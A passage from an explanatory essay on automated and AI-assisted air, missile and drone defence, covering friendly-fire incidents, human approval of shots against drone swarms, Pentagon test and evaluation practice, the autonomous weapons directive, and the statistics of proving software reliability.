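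The Kuwaiti case, if one pilot was responsible, shows that a person can also repeat a mistake, though that pilot's error would not automatically spread to other aircraft. Batteries that share a model could all make the same error, so even asking a neighbouring battery might not catch it.

Stock exchanges limit this kind of runaway error with circuit breakers, which halt trading after a sudden fall. Scharre points out that no outside authority can impose such a halt in war, so armed forces would have to build their own circuit breakers. A battery could, for example, fire a fixed number of automatic shots before a person had to renew its permission. The limit is hard to set because an attacker could send more missiles than it allows, and the main reason to use automatic mode is to handle many targets at once.

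### Interceptors in orbit

Golden Dome's space-based interceptors would leave the least time to stop a wrong shot, because they are meant to hit a missile before its engine stops, while it is still bright, slow and carrying all its warheads. Gopalaswamy and Dant report that the Space Force has signed agreements worth up to $3.2 billion with 12 companies to prototype such interceptors by 2028.

The time available for a decision is

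burn time − time to detect and track the missile − the interceptor's flight time

Suppose a missile's engine burns for 180 seconds, detection and tracking take 60, and an interceptor covers 4 kilometres a second. That leaves 120 seconds to decide and for the interceptor to fly. Every second spent deciding shortens the interceptor's reach by 4 kilometres.

| Time to decide | Reach | Interceptors needed in orbit, compared with an instant decision |
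|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 480 km | 1 |
| 15 seconds | 420 km | 1.3 times as many |
| 30 seconds | 360 km | 1.8 times as many |
| 60 seconds | 240 km | 4 times as many |

The last column follows from geometry. Interceptors circle the Earth, so only those nearby can help, and the area each one covers is proportional to the square of its reach. These are invented round numbers that ignore the time an interceptor takes to accelerate, but they show why designers would press for automatic firing, since half a minute of human thought could nearly double the number of interceptors needed.

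Officials have not said publicly whether an operator could call off an interceptor in flight. If a wrong shot can't be stopped, the harm depends on what it was aimed at. If the supposed launch was a reflection, the interceptor would find nothing, and the defender would lose an expensive weapon and some coverage. If it was a rocket carrying a satellite or astronauts, the interceptor could destroy it. Even with a real missile, a hit while its engines are burning may not destroy the warhead, which could then fall short of its target and land in a third country.

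Another state might not recognise a miss as a mistake, even if it did no harm. Its satellites could detect several engines firing in orbit above its territory, and an interceptor heading down towards a launch site could look like a weapon aimed at the ground. Interceptors able to hit a rising rocket could probably threaten some satellites too. The US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, gave other states more reason for suspicion on 14 September 2026, when he said that the United States already had space control weapons in orbit, according to Gopalaswamy and Dant.

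Rules could exclude many wrong targets before any alarm. The system could ignore launches that another state has announced, or fire automatically only after several missiles have been launched within a minute. The second rule would spare nearly all satellite launches, but it would let through a single missile from a country such as North Korea, one of the threats Golden Dome is meant to stop.

### When holding fire kills

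The case for automation is that people also die when a defence system fires too late or not at all. On 28 January 2024 a drone struck Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 40. It arrived as a friendly drone was returning, and nobody fired an interceptor. An Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait the day before Kuwaiti forces shot down the F-15Es. In the 1991 Gulf War a fault in the timing software kept a Patriot battery from engaging a missile that killed 28 people.

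Patriot's record in 2003 is also better than its two wrong shots suggest. None of the nine Iraqi missiles its crews engaged caused damage or deaths. After the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire, no more missiles came, which Hawley attributes to luck. He accepts near-autonomous operation against a large ballistic missile attack if crews have enough experience to know when the system is likely to be wrong.

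The balance also depends on what a wrong shot would hit. If the crew at Tower 22 had shot down its own returning drone, the loss would have been money, whereas the mistaken shot at the Tornado killed two people. Commanders could therefore allow automatic fire at small, slow drones, or at objects on a ballistic path with no aircraft near their predicted course, and require a person to approve any shot at something that might have a crew. The condition about nearby aircraft is necessary because, without it, the rule for ballistic objects would have permitted the second Patriot shooting.

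*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a minimum time for human review so that operators do not just rubber-stamp the system's decisions. It excludes time-critical defences, which probably include most of the systems described here. A minimum of a few seconds would not have saved the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down had about a minute. They needed working IFF codes and a link to someone who knew where the friendly aircraft were.

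## Can errors be corrected when a defence must answer a drone swarm?

When many drones arrive together, a crew can often correct a mistake about the whole group, such as misjudging whose drones they are, but it rarely has time to correct a mistake about one of them. "Swarm" here means any mass arrival, whether or not the drones coordinate. Learned models already guide some of the interceptor drones that Ukraine flies against such attacks. Each of the American mistakes described below involved a single object, and AI is not named as a cause in any public account of them.

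### Two hundred seconds

Suppose a radar detects drones 10 kilometres away, flying at 50 metres a second, so that they will arrive in 200 seconds. If an operator needs ten seconds to examine a track and approve a shot, one person can approve shots at 20 drones before they arrive.

The real number of approvals is lower because interceptors need time to reach their targets. An interceptor that flies at 80 metres a second and must hit its target at least a kilometre from the base has to launch while the drone is about 1.6 kilometres away. That leaves about 167 seconds, enough for 16 approvals. Against jet-powered drones flying at 150 metres a second, there would be time for four. Ukraine's mobile fire groups, which shoot at drones from vehicles, sometimes have less time than one approval takes. Faster Russian drones can cut their reaction time from about a minute to as little as six seconds,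 according to Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*.

More operators would help if they didn't all target the same drones, but trained operators are scarce. УНІАН's *Дрони почнуть боротися з дронами*, which summarises a New York Times report, quotes the Ukrainian manufacturer SkyFall as saying it can build 50,000 interceptors a month, and names the shortage of trained operators as the main problem.

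Case-by-case approval can sometimes keep up with a large attack. Russia launched about 273 drones a day at Ukraine in the week of 22 to 28 November 2026, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. At ten seconds each, approvals for the whole country would take about 46 minutes a day. Approval breaks down when the drones reach one place at the same time, which an attacker can arrange.

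### Tower 22

A crew can also miss a single drone when it has minutes to respond, as happened at Tower 22 in Jordan. The day after the attack, officials quoted in the Associated Press' *Enemy drone that killed American troops in Jordan* (2024) thought the crew might have mistaken the attacking drone for a returning American one. The Washington Post (2025), which obtained the Army's investigation, gives a different account.

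At 5.30 a.m. the night crew was watching an American drone return from a surveillance flight. A minute later an unknown object appeared on the screen, approaching from the south. The crew kept watching the friendly drone, with the base's powerful camera still pointed at it, and the explosion came about four minutes later. Crew members told investigators that they had seen only two objects, which they took for birds or thought too far away to matter. The attack wounded more than 70 people, up from an early count of more than 40.

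The base had jammers but nothing that could shoot a drone down, because the Army's regional command had refused a request for such a weapon. The best remaining protection was to take cover, but nobody gave the order. A false alarm would have disrupted the sleep of about 350 people. An enlisted soldier was in charge of the shift, and investigators found that the crew "did not feel fully empowered to make important decisions".

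The crew could not tell from the radar whether an object was a drone. A learned classifier might have made that distinction, or at least prompted someone to point the camera at the object. In a swarm, though, a single camera could examine only one object at a time, however many the software flagged.

### Approving a shot, a group or everything

Suppose 60 drones approach together. Of these, 57 are attacking and three are friendly drones coming home, which the software has wrongly labelled hostile. The operator has 167 seconds and correctly identifies every drone they examine, and every interceptor hits.

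| Arrangement | Attackers that get through | Friendly drones lost | Errors a person can still stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each shot | About 42 | None | A wrong label on any object examined |
| Approve a group or zone | None | None if they fly apart from the attackers, three if they are mixed in | A wrong group, direction or time |
| Automatic fire with a veto | None | About two | Only the wrong shots that the operator notices |

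An operator has time to examine the same 16 objects whether approving each shot or vetoing automatic ones. If every shot needs approval, the defence does not fire at the other 44, and the attackers among them get through. If the system fires unless the operator objects, it shoots at all 44, including, on average, two of the three friendly drones.

Group approval lets the operator consider all 60 objects in 150 seconds, by spending 25 seconds on each of six groups. That is long enough to check where a group came from and whether any friendly flight is due from that direction. A commander can also approve a zone in advance, for example by permitting fire at anything below 1,000 metres in a certain area for the next ten minutes, except in a corridor for returning drones. Most of the checking then happens before the attack, when there is time for it, but the crew probably can't save a friendly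 drone that strays out of its corridor.

US Africa Command (AFRICOM) tested a form of group approval between 27 April and 1 May 2026. In its CURTAIN CALL system, cameras and sensors alert an operator, whose approval launches a "curtain" of defensive drones. Defense Daily's *U.S. AFRICOM Experimenting With ‘Zone Defense’ Concept For Countering Drones* describes nine interceptors in a three-by-three pattern. AFRICOM said the system tracked coordinated threats and responded faster than in earlier tests, but in its announcement it didn't give an interception rate or say whether an operator could call the curtain back.

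### Who shoots at what

Once a group is approved, software has to match interceptors to drones. The obvious method, giving each drone the nearest interceptor in turn, can work badly. Suppose interceptor A could reach drone 1 in 20 seconds and drone 2 in 30, while interceptor B would need 25 seconds for drone 1 and 60 for drone 2. If A goes to drone 1, B takes 60 seconds to reach drone 2. Swapping them means both drones are reached within 30 seconds, and drone 2, flying at 50 metres a second, travels 1.5 kilometres less.

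Each match depends on the others, so vetoing one can change the rest. If the operator forbids A from attacking drone 2, A is free for another target, and the best plan for the remaining drones may change. The program can recalculate in an instant, but the operator must then check a new list.

Wrong labels also waste interceptors. Russia mixes cheap decoys with its attack drones. Suppose 20 attack drones and 20 decoys approach a defender with 30 interceptors, each with an 80 per cent chance of hitting. If the software can tell them apart, the defender can fire one interceptor at every attack drone and a second at ten of them, and an average of 2.4 get through. If it can't, and the defender fires one interceptor at each of 30 targets picked at random, about eight attack drones get through.

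Lasers have a stricter limit. Gopalaswamy and Dant point out that a laser engages one target at a time and has to hold its beam on it for seconds. If each drone took five seconds, including the time to turn to the next, one laser could destroy at most 40 in 200 seconds.

A microwave weapon can disable many drones with one pulse. In August 2025 Epirus demonstrated its Leonidas system in Indiana and reported that it disabled all 61 drones flown, 49 of them with a single pulse (Epirus, 2025). Axios' *Electromagnetic weapon zaps drone swarm in seconds* (2025) reported that observers from several US services and foreign countries watched. The weapon can be selective to some extent. In one scenario, according to New Atlas, an audience member chose one of two drones and Leonidas disabled that one first. Sparing one friendly drone among 49 attackers would be much harder, and the published accounts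 describe no such test. A single approval to fire such a wide pulse could disable dozens of drones, and nobody could recall any part of the pulse once it was fired.

### One wrong label, many wrong shots

Suppose a classifier mistakes one attack drone in ten for a decoy. If its mistakes are random, it will misjudge about two drones in a swarm of 20, and the chance that it misjudges all 20 is negligible. But drones of the same model give the classifier similar data. If the mistakes all involve one model of drone, and the enemy sends 20 of that model, the classifier will probably get all 20 wrong. The average error rate is the same in both cases, so a test that reports only the average would not reveal the difference.

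The same similarity can make errors easier to correct. If the software sorts the swarm by appearance and the operator checks one drone of each type against a camera image, one correction can relabel the other 19 of that type. This is probably a better use of 16 examinations than checking drones in order of arrival. The method fails if a friendly drone looks like the attackers and is grouped with them.

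Shared command software can spread a wrong label to every weapon on a site. In September 2026, US Northern Command's Falcon Peak exercise in Arizona used one command program, Anduril's Lattice, for all its counter-drone equipment. At least 20 companies had to feed their sensor data, radar tracks and targeting data into it (Vincent, 2026, *What's unique about Northcom's Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise*). This lets buyers easily combine equipment and move it between sites. It could also give every weapon the positions of friendly drones. But if the program marked a friendly drone as hostile, a second weapon that received the same track would not be an independent check.

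In a case from January 2026, Ukrainian interceptor drones brought down a Ukrainian Switchblade 600, an American-made attack drone, after a monitoring system marked it as hostile. Ukrainian forces had launched it at an important target, but Ukrainian jamming cut its control link, so it flew back to a fallback point and circled near Ukrainian positions. The interceptor drones' crew took it for a Russian V2U, according to Новини Донбасу's *«Вогонь по своїх»*, which quotes the Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov. He blames similar shapes, pilots having only seconds to identify a target, and commanders demanding immediate results. The report doesn't specify whether the monitoring system used AI.

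### Calling back an interceptor drone

An interceptor drone should be easier to call off than a missile. In the example above, an interceptor launched at once would take 77 seconds to meet a drone first seen at 10 kilometres, compared with under 20 seconds for the missile in the last section. An interceptor drone can also turn round, land and fly again, if its operator still has a link to it and the software accepts the order.

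Ukraine's newest interceptors leave less for the operator to do after launch. In June 2026 its defence ministry announced that a system automating 95 per cent of interception, from launch to impact, had passed combat tests in the Kharkiv region. Zavadska (2026), in *Ukraine Scales Up Autonomous Drones That Intercept Shaheds*, reported that Ukraine was expanding the system's use. The 95 per cent figure is the share of the process that is automated, not the success rate.

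*ШI-перехоплення* (Богапов, 2026) describes how the operator watches the airspace, chooses a target on the screen and gives the final command. The software then takes over completely, calculating the approach, recognising the target's outline and steering to the hit. The description doesn't mention a way to cancel. In a demonstration of SkyFall's interceptor for the New York Times, the AI spotted a decoy well before the pilot did, so the software may improve the choice of target. SkyFall trains its models on more than 10,000 videos of real interceptions.

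Jamming can remove any chance to cancel an attack. Many Ukrainian attack drones have a "target lock", which keeps them flying towards a target that a person has chosen, even if they then lose the link, according to El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst for a Ukrainian regiment, told Business Insider that this is useful because operators often lose the signal shortly before impact. These are attack drones, not interceptors, but an interceptor's designer must also decide what it should do when the link fails.

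If an interceptor breaks off when jamming cuts its link to the operator, an enemy can defeat the defence with a jammer, but if it carries on, nobody can correct a wrong choice of target. A compromise would be to let it carry on alone only in the last five seconds, which would leave the operator 72 of the 77 seconds to cancel. That would help against jamming that works best close to the target, but not against jamming near the launch site.

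Breaking off isn't always safe either. Returning to the fallback point was a sensible response when the Switchblade lost its link, but it led to the drone's destruction. Neighbouring units need to know where drones go when they lose contact.

Links also fail for political or commercial reasons. In October 2026, restrictions on American satellite services exposed Ukraine's reliance on US technology, according to Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026).

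### A balloon and a border drone

In early February 2026, the Pentagon allowed US Customs and Border Protection to use an anti-drone laser near El Paso, Texas, before it had met with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which controls civil airspace, to review the risks. The FAA closed the airspace over the city, planning to keep it closed for ten days, but reopened it after about eight hours, according to *Pentagon shoots down US Customs and Border Protection drone with laser system* (Muntean, Skores and Dautrich, 2026).

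Accounts of what the laser hit differ. The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, blamed a drug cartel's drone and wrote that "the threat has been neutralized". Michigan Public (2026) reported that an unnamed US official told NPR that CBP had shot down what now appeared to be a party balloon. But the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) includes a report that nothing was hit. The public evidence that the target was a balloon is decent, but the evidence that the laser destroyed it is weaker.

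The second case is better documented. On 25 or 26 February, the military used a laser to shoot down a "seemingly threatening" drone that belonged to CBP near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles from El Paso. Members of Congress disclosed the mistake, and the agencies confirmed an engagement in military airspace, away from commercial aircraft. CBP had not told the Pentagon that its drone would be there, according to CBS News' *Military laser misfire downs CBP drone in West Texas*.

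Neither case involved a swarm, so the crews did not have to divide their attention among dozens of targets. A list of friendly flights, or a call to the agency that had used the same kind of laser two weeks earlier, would probably have saved the drone.

The Pentagon and the FAA held joint laser safety tests in New Mexico in March, according to Ding's *Pentagon and FAA to conduct anti-drone laser tests* (2026). By September the military was coordinating regularly with the FAA and had used a laser to bring down 11 drones in less than two weeks, officials said in CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon*. That coordination protects airliners from the beam, but protecting friendly drones also requires the agencies that fly them to share their plans. Sharing plans will matter more as the weapons spread. In October the Pentagon named four directed-energy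 weapons, the class that includes lasers and microwaves, for use at bases in the United States, according to Scanlon's *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases* (2026).

### Errors that a defence can survive

Nobody died in either Texas incident, and a defender can replace a drone or a wasted interceptor. Ukrainian soldiers routinely accept such losses. Some shoot at any drone they see, jam every frequency or cut the control cables of fibre-optic drones with scissors, according to УНІАН's *Українські бійці в хаосі війни знищують власні дрони, "щоб перестрахуватися"*, a summary of a Business Insider report. An executive at a Ukrainian drone maker called friendly fire and friendly jamming one of the main causes of equipment losses at the front, but thought it might be better to shoot down anything that looks like a drone and comes within 100 metres. Ukraine's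 battle management system, Delta, now tracks friendly drones, which may reduce the losses.

Frequent attacks also expose faults quickly. Russia launched 1,126 jet-powered drones in the last full week of November. A fault that let through one in 50 of them would have shown up more than 20 times that week, whereas a nuclear warning system might run for decades without a real attack to detect.

The results have improved. In October, Ukraine stopped 66 per cent of jet-powered drones and 89 per cent of conventional Shahed-type drones, according to UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026*. In the November week the share for jets was 77 per cent. The Ukrainian General Staff's figures include drones stopped by aircraft, missiles, guns and jamming as well as by interceptor drones, so they can't show how much AI contributed.

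Russia learns from the same attacks. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026) report in *A war of drones* that Ukraine expanded its use of interceptor drones in the spring, but Russia then increased its launches of jet-powered drones from about 350 in June to 1,500 in July, and the gap between launches and interceptions widened again. A model trained on videos of slower drones would presumably also need examples of the faster ones.

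Ukraine can absorb the loss of a Switchblade, but a missed attack drone may kill people. Vivdych (2026) reports in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* that 255 jet-powered drones and roughly 70 others got past the defences in that same November week. Some of the others may have been decoys, but on one night at the start of the month, 39 of 193 drones got through and Ukraine recorded strikes at 26 locations.

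The argument that mistaken shots do little harm is also weaker where crewed aircraft fly. The last section suggested allowing automatic fire at small, slow drones and requiring a person to approve shots at anything that might have a crew. Jet-powered drones made up nearly 60 per cent of the November launches, so a rule based on low speed would not cover most of them. Size, height and closed airspace could still distinguish many jet-powered drones from crewed aircraft, though less reliably when a radar is damaged or a pilot is off course.

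Armed forces learn from frequent events only if someone records them properly. The head of US Northern Command has put drone incursions at American military installations at one or two a day, according to Cory Siskind, whose company, Base Operations, sells software for analysing them. In *AFWERX moves to operationalize counter-drone analytics prototype as unauthorized incursions surge* (Vincent, 2026), Siskind said that some deployed officers still logged sightings in spreadsheets, and that one Air Force command had sent its detections away for two months of analysis and received slides that were already out of date. Siskind has a product to sell, but the example is specific, and Russia quadrupled its launches of jet-powered drones in less than two months.

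## How are these systems tested, and how much can a test prove?

Ukraine can judge a change to its drone defences within days, because Russia attacks almost every night. A nuclear warning system may never face a real attack, so engineers test it against substitutes for one. Developers first test whether the equipment works as designed. Ordinary crews then use it under realistic conditions in operational tests. A separate Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), approves the operational test plans of major programmes and reports to Congress every year. The defence secretary cut the office's staff sharply in 2025.

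DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) covers the year to September 2025. Its missile defence chapter doesn't identify any learned model, so its findings are evidence about conventional systems. It includes 22 tests that the Missile Defense Agency ran or joined, and DOT&E observed five of them. The table below lists the main test methods, roughly from the least realistic to the most.

| Method | Example from 2024–25 | What it can miss |
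|---|---|---|
| Recorded data | Data gathered during two Air Force missile tests | Launches that nobody noticed, and new types of missile |
| Simulation | Aegis models run against ballistic and hypersonic missiles | Anything the programmers left out |
| Real equipment, simulated missiles | Ground test of the homeland defence with its new Alaskan radar | Surprises in what a real sensor picks up |
| Deliberate attack by testers | Search for ways to hack a warning radar in England | Methods the testers don't know |
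| Intercept flight | Interceptor fired from Guam at a target missile | Large attacks and most combinations of conditions |
| Shadow running | None made public for missile warning | How a crew would act on the new alerts |
| Live operation | Defence of Israel and Qatar, June 2025 | Attacks the enemy hasn't tried |

### Recordings and simulations

Engineers can replay recorded sensor data to a new program as often as they like and compare its answers with what they know happened. This is cheap, and the noise in the data is real. But if nobody noticed a faint launch at the time, the recording has no label for it, and a program that misses it again will appear to be right. The recorded data also don't change with the program's choices, so if the new program would have pointed a radar in another direction, there are no data from that direction.

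A simulation can respond to the system being tested, and it can include missiles that nobody has fired. Before testers rely on one, somebody should accredit it, which means formally judging it good enough for a particular use. DOT&E reported that independent accreditation had sped up but large gaps remained. Patriot had no accredited model for these tests, and nobody had validated the models of intercept debris. Debris matters because a second interceptor may have to find its target among the fragments from the first hit.

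The Missile Defense Agency had been building a single digital simulation of the whole defence, but it withdrew the funding in fiscal 2024, and the project received none the next year. DOT&E concluded that the system's effectiveness "cannot be fully assessed without such a tool". Sherman (2025), in *DOT&E warns of key missile defense assessment gap*, had reported the same warning a year earlier.

The stand-ins for enemy missiles are also out of date. DOT&E has warned since fiscal 2021 that adversaries develop missiles faster than the agency develops targets and computer models of them. DOT&E suggests adjustable threats, so that testers can vary features such as a missile's speed or decoys step by step instead of copying one known type. Testers could then find where the defence starts to fail, even without knowing exactly what the enemy has built.

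### Real equipment and hostile testers

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the real computers to a simulation that sends them artificial sensor data. This can expose faults in the links between systems, like the faulty circuit at NORAD in 1980. The agency found many such problems in a rehearsal before its latest series of ground tests. But because the sensor data come from a simulation, they will not include a reflection that no programmer thought of. Engineers also have to keep the artificial data away from live screens, since a test scenario caused the 1979 false alarm.

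Other testers look for weaknesses in the system with the owner's cooperation, then attack it as an enemy would. The agency put the Alaskan radar and the network that links its sensors and weapons through both stages in October 2024. DOT&E found that nobody had yet tested the whole defence rigorously against cyber-attack under realistic conditions. Delays, unavailable equipment and parts that could not be tested in their current form had reduced the planned tests. The gap matters for warning because an intruder in a shared network could forge satellite and radar reports that agree with each other.

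Tests of learned models also need to include attacks such as images designed to fool them or poisoned training data. DOT&E's cyber assessment programme was still working out how to do this, and held three working groups in fiscal 2025 to review methods and tools for assessing AI.

The public report contains very little about missile-warning software. It covers one ground station, a transportable unit that processes data from the infrared warning satellites and from sensors that detect nuclear explosions. The Space Force finished the operational test in December 2024, DOT&E submitted a classified report in March 2025, and the Space Force accepted the station in April. The only public recommendation is to carry out all the recommendations in the classified report. Outsiders can't tell how often the station missed a launch or raised a false alarm.

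Such a test can reveal poor reliability, as the same office's findings on an infrared pod for Navy fighters show. The pod was required to average 40 hours between failures. It averaged four in the operational test, and 12 after two software updates. Many of the faults were found only in the later stages of testing, because the developers had done little testing of their own on representative hardware.

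### Twelve hits in 20 attempts

The US system for defending its homeland against intercontinental missiles, Ground-based Midcourse Defense, has interceptors in Alaska and California. Between October 1999 and December 2023, they hit the target in 12 of 20 attempts, excluding a 2007 test in which the target missile failed. They missed three times in a row in 2010 and 2013, then hit four times in a row. No homeland interceptor flew in fiscal 2025. In June 2025, a radar in Alaska tracked a target resembling an intercontinental missile, and the system simulated the intercept.

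Twelve hits in 20 tests is 60 per cent, but with so few trials the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate is about 36 to 81 per cent. The last four hits are more relevant to today's interceptors than the misses of the early 2000s, but four out of four is compatible with a true rate as low as 47 per cent. The tests were also easier than a real attack would be. DOT&E notes that the agency often designs flight tests to demonstrate one new capability rather than for operational realism.

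A defender can improve the odds by firing several interceptors at each missile. If each has a 60 per cent chance of hitting and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one of four hits is 97 per cent. Suppose instead that a shared fault makes all four miss one time in ten, and that each has an independent two-thirds chance of hitting otherwise. A single interceptor still hits 60 per cent of the time on average, but the chance of at least one hit falls to 89 per cent. Twenty test flights, most of them with one interceptor, can't distinguish these two cases.

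DOT&E judges, without giving a percentage, that the system has shown it can defend the United States from "a small number of ballistic missile threats employing simple countermeasures", provided all its sensors are working with it. It also judges that regional defences have shown they can stop a small number of medium- or intermediate-range missiles and representative raids by short-range ones. For the Aegis ships, neither flight tests nor models have yet covered all the expected missile types or raid sizes.

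### Running beside the old system

In shadow running, a new program receives live data alongside the old one, but only engineers see its results. This tests the program on real glare, outages and launches, and its mistakes harm nobody as long as it has no connection for sending warnings.

In a given month, the old program might report 1,760 real launches and the new one 1,780, with 1,750 appearing on both lists. The new program would then have found 30 that the old one missed, and missed ten that the old one found. That is good evidence for the new program, but it leaves out the launches that both missed. If the misses were independent, the new program's detection rate would be 1,750/1,760, or 99.4 per cent, and the old one's would be 1,750/1,780, or 98.3 per cent. Both would then miss about one launch in 10,000. Faint launches are hard for both programs to detect, so the two probably miss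 more than that. Staff could partly check this against launches that other countries announce.

Shadow running shows little about how the crew would respond, because they never receive the new alerts and so never have to decide whether to believe them. It also tests the model only on events that occur during the trial, which are unlikely to include a major war. Still, the satellites already supply the data, so it is a cheap way to compare a learned model with the software it would replace.

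Combat tests the equipment and crew together against a real enemy. DOT&E called the agency's analysis of real attacks "highly valuable" for improving software and for deciding what to add to the test programme. During fiscal 2025, Aegis ships and THAAD batteries helped defend Israel, and Patriot "showed some capability" against the Iranian salvo at al-Udeid.

Testers can't always get combat data. DOT&E, the office that evaluates Patriot, has no access to the US Army's data on the system's use in Ukraine, one of its longest periods of use in war. Combat data also apply only to the version of a system that was in use at the time. The Missile Defense Agency has been updating THAAD's software in response to real attacks, and DOT&E wants operational tests of those updates too.

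It isn't certain that anyone will collect such evidence for newer AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The ten include tools that identify targets and process surveillance. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor them continuously after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which may explain part of the uncertainty, but monitoring is easier to include in the original design than to add later.

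### What changes when the software learns

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), written for the department's own test teams, treats AI that follows hand-written rules as "just software", which standard methods can test. It says comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many machine learning components. Their outputs are hard to predict, can change with small changes in the input, and depend in complicated ways on the training data. Test teams therefore find it hard to generalise from the cases they have tried.

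If software follows a simple rule, such as raising an alert whenever a hot spot's brightness passes a threshold, an engineer can test one spot just below the threshold and one just above, and infer how the software will treat the rest. A learned model may have hundreds of millions of parameters and no single threshold to test around. The guidebook therefore calls for test teams to join at the start of development, and it covers testing datasets as well as models and complete systems.

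Engineers have to keep the test data separate from the training data. A satellite may take hundreds of images of one launch, so if engineers shuffle all the images and set aside a tenth for testing, nearly every launch will appear in both sets. The model can then score well by recognising launches from the training data. To prevent this, engineers need to set aside whole launches, and preferably whole regions or missile types.

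A test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If 20 models that each have a true error rate of 5 per cent are tested on the same 300 events, they will make 15 errors on average, but the best of them will typically make only about eight, by luck. The team that picks it will report an error rate of under 3 per cent for a model that is no better than the others. Testing it on a fresh set that the developers have never had would expose this.

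Test data should also cover the conditions in which the system will work. Four seasons, four times of day, three levels of cloud, ten regions, 20 types of missile and six satellites make 57,600 combinations. At 60 launches a day, collecting one example of each would take more than two and a half years even if launches were spread evenly across the combinations, which they are not. Statisticians reduce the number of tests by choosing them so that every pair of conditions occurs at least once. Here that takes at least 200 tests, because there are 200 pairs of region and missile type, and a good design needs few more. The method can miss a fault that appears only when three conditions coincide. DOT&E recommends this kind of planned experiment to get the most from scarce tests.

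The model also changes, and the Department of Defense says that continual refinement requires continual evaluation. If engineers retrain a model every month, each version encounters about 1,800 launches before the next replaces it. Results from earlier versions are still useful, but engineers cannot assume they apply to the new one.

### The directive on autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* applies to weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator. Testers must check it again after changes, including those that result from machine learning. Senior officials have to review most such weapons before development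 and again before fielding.

Most of the systems in this field don't need the senior review, but they must still be tested. Breaking Defense noted that the directive's 2023 version exempts some weapons that an operator supervises and that attack equipment, not people. The exemption covers the defence of bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks, which is what Patriot and Aegis do in their automatic modes. The deputy defence secretary can also waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need". In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. The directive doesn't apply to a warning system that only informs people, because such a system is not a weapon.

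The current text dates from January 2023, when the Pentagon left "the core of the directive" unchanged, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023). A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. That deadline passed in early September, and there is no public sign of a new version.

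Before the Pentagon revised its autonomous weapons policy in 2023, CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* asked it to define how reviewers should treat a retrained model. The revised policy calls for a new review if changes to a weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings are substantial. Someone must still judge whether a particular retraining is substantial, which an annual review of the policy won't do.

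### Three million events

Suppose a system handles *n* events without an error, and the events are independent and representative of those it will meet in use. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of no errors is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually reject values of *p* that make this chance less than 5 per cent. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because ln 0.05 is about −3. So 300 events without an error support a claim that the error rate is below 1 per cent, and 3,000 support a claim that it is below 0.1 per cent.

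A system must handle three million events without an error to support a claim that it makes only one error in a million. If Buckley runs three shifts, the estimate is 18 to 60 launches a day, so reaching three million would take about 137 years at the upper end and 456 years at the lower end. A single error would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million events. One error in a million is not an excessive standard, since a system handling 60 events a day would still make an error about every 46 years.

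Tests for false alarms can draw on more data than tests of launch detection, because harmless hot spots are far more common than launches. A system that examined 10,000 a day would reach three million in 300 days. But thousands of hot spots on one sunlit bank of cloud are nearly the same event, so the number of independent trials is much smaller. Supporting a claim that the system will raise a false alarm of nuclear attack less than once a century takes 300 years without such an alarm.

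In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that testing can't practically demonstrate the reliability such software needs. Aircraft designers aim for critical systems that fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule above, demonstrating that would take one computer about 342,000 years without failure, or 10,000 computers 34 years. Butler and Finelli also examined models that extrapolate from how quickly engineers are finding and removing faults, and found that these still required too much testing. Running more copies wouldn't shorten the test for warning software, because 10,000 copies that receive the same satellite data add nothing to a test of one.

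*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, uses probability to estimate how much a failure-free test can prove. If testers start with no strong opinion about a program and it runs for a time *t* without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time *s* without failing is *t*/(*t* + *s*). After one year without a failure, the chance of a second such year is 50 per cent, and the chance of another 20 such years is about 5 per cent. Testers can be much more confident than that only if they had good reasons to trust the program before the test.

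A computer could simulate three million launches in far less than 137 years, and this is worth doing because it will find many faults. But the rule then limits the error rate only on simulated launches. If the simulation misrepresents one real launch in a thousand, no number of runs can support a claim of one error in a million real launches. The problem is worse for a large nuclear attack, because there are no representative trials.

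By the same arithmetic, drone defence is easier to test. At about 273 drones a day, Ukraine could gather 300 trials in little more than a day, enough to support a claim of one error in a hundred. The trials must still be representative, and Russia may change its drones before the result is of much use.

### Ways round the limit

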